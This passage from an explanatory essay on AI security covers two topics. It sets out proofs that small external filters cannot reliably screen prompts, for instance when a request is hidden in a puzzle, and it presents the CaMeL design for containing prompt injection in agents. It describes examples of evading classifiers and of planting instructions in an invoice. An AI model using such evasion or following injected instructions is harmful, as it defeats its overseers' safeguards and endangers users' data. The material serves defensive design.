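*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from standard cryptographic assumptions. It finds computational barriers to filtering both prompts and answers when the filter is separate from the model and can't examine its internals. For example, a request could be hidden in a puzzle that takes a lot of computation to solve. A small, fast filter has to accept or reject the prompt before it can solve the puzzle, while the larger model has time to solve it and respond to the request.

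This is a serious concern for classifiers that developers deliberately keep small to save compute. A filter as capable as the model could do better, but would roughly double the compute needed for every answer. Anthropic's probe reads the model's internal signals, so it falls outside the setting of the proof. This is a reason to prefer such probes to equally small classifiers that read only the text, though it doesn't make the probes secure.

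None of the three results predicts how long an attacker will need. They are consistent with a jailbreak taking ten minutes or ten years, and patching can increase that time. They do count against any plan that assumes patching can end once the developer has found the last flaw.

### Limiting what a successful attack can do

The strongest alternative to rapid patching is for the developer to assume that some attacks will succeed and design the agent so that a hijacked model can do little damage. This lowers the harm per success in the harm formula, and it protects the first victim as well as later ones. It doesn't require examples of the attack or fast detection, and it works even if there are too many flaws to find and patch.

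CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, applies this idea to prompt injection. Suppose a user asks an agent to send a financial report to the accountant whose address is on the latest invoice. The system handles the request roughly as follows.

1. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program: find the invoice, extract the address, fetch the report, send it.
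2. A second model reads the invoice and extracts the address. It has no access to tools, so it can't send or delete anything.
3. Ordinary software runs the program and keeps track of where each piece of data came from.
4. Before each action, the software checks a policy. The policy might forbid sending an internal report to an address taken from outside material unless the user approves.

If the invoice contains a hidden instruction to delete the user's files, nothing happens, because the program has no step for deleting files. A false address is more dangerous because the program does send an email, so the system also needs the check in the last step.

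This approach largely avoids the impossibility proofs because the policy check only has to establish where the data came from and where it is going, which ordinary software can record. Rewording or encoding a text doesn't change that record, whereas a filter has to work out what the text means, however cleverly someone has disguised it.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) compares CaMeL with simpler restrictions. A sandbox that lets an agent send email can't prevent a hijacked agent from putting private data in a plausible message. CaMeL can check each message and block it based on what it contains and where that content came from. CaMeL also suits companies that can't retrain the models they use.

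The design has substantial drawbacks. Someone has to write policies for every tool, and a policy that is too strict will block ordinary work or trigger so many approval requests that users stop reading them. Some tasks also don't fit a program written in advance. If a user asks an agent to do whatever a colleague's email requests, the agent can't know the steps until it has read the email, and it shouldn't blindly obey what the email says.

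CaMeL also can't guarantee that the second model reads correctly. A hidden instruction could make it summarise a contract wrongly, and the user might act on the summary even though the software followed every rule. Like other limits on an agent's powers, the design offers little protection against jailbreaks. The closest equivalents for jailbreaks are leaving dangerous material out of the training, as Moonshot did, or giving the most capable version only to trusted people.

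The software that enforces the rules can have flaws too. CaMeL's programs use a restricted form of Python, and *Operationalizing CaMeL* warns that some Python features make it hard to prove in advance where data can flow. Developers still have to patch such flaws, as OpenAI did with the pop-up windows in ChatGPT's Lockdown Mode.

The effects of restrictions and patches on expected harm also multiply. In the example at the start, a better design that prevents 95% of successful injections from doing any harm would reduce the expected harm from 110 to 5.5. Also detecting the attack in two days instead of ten would reduce it to 1.5. The second improvement is small in absolute terms, so a developer who has already restricted an agent this tightly might do better to spend the money on detecting jailbreaks, which the restrictions don't stop.
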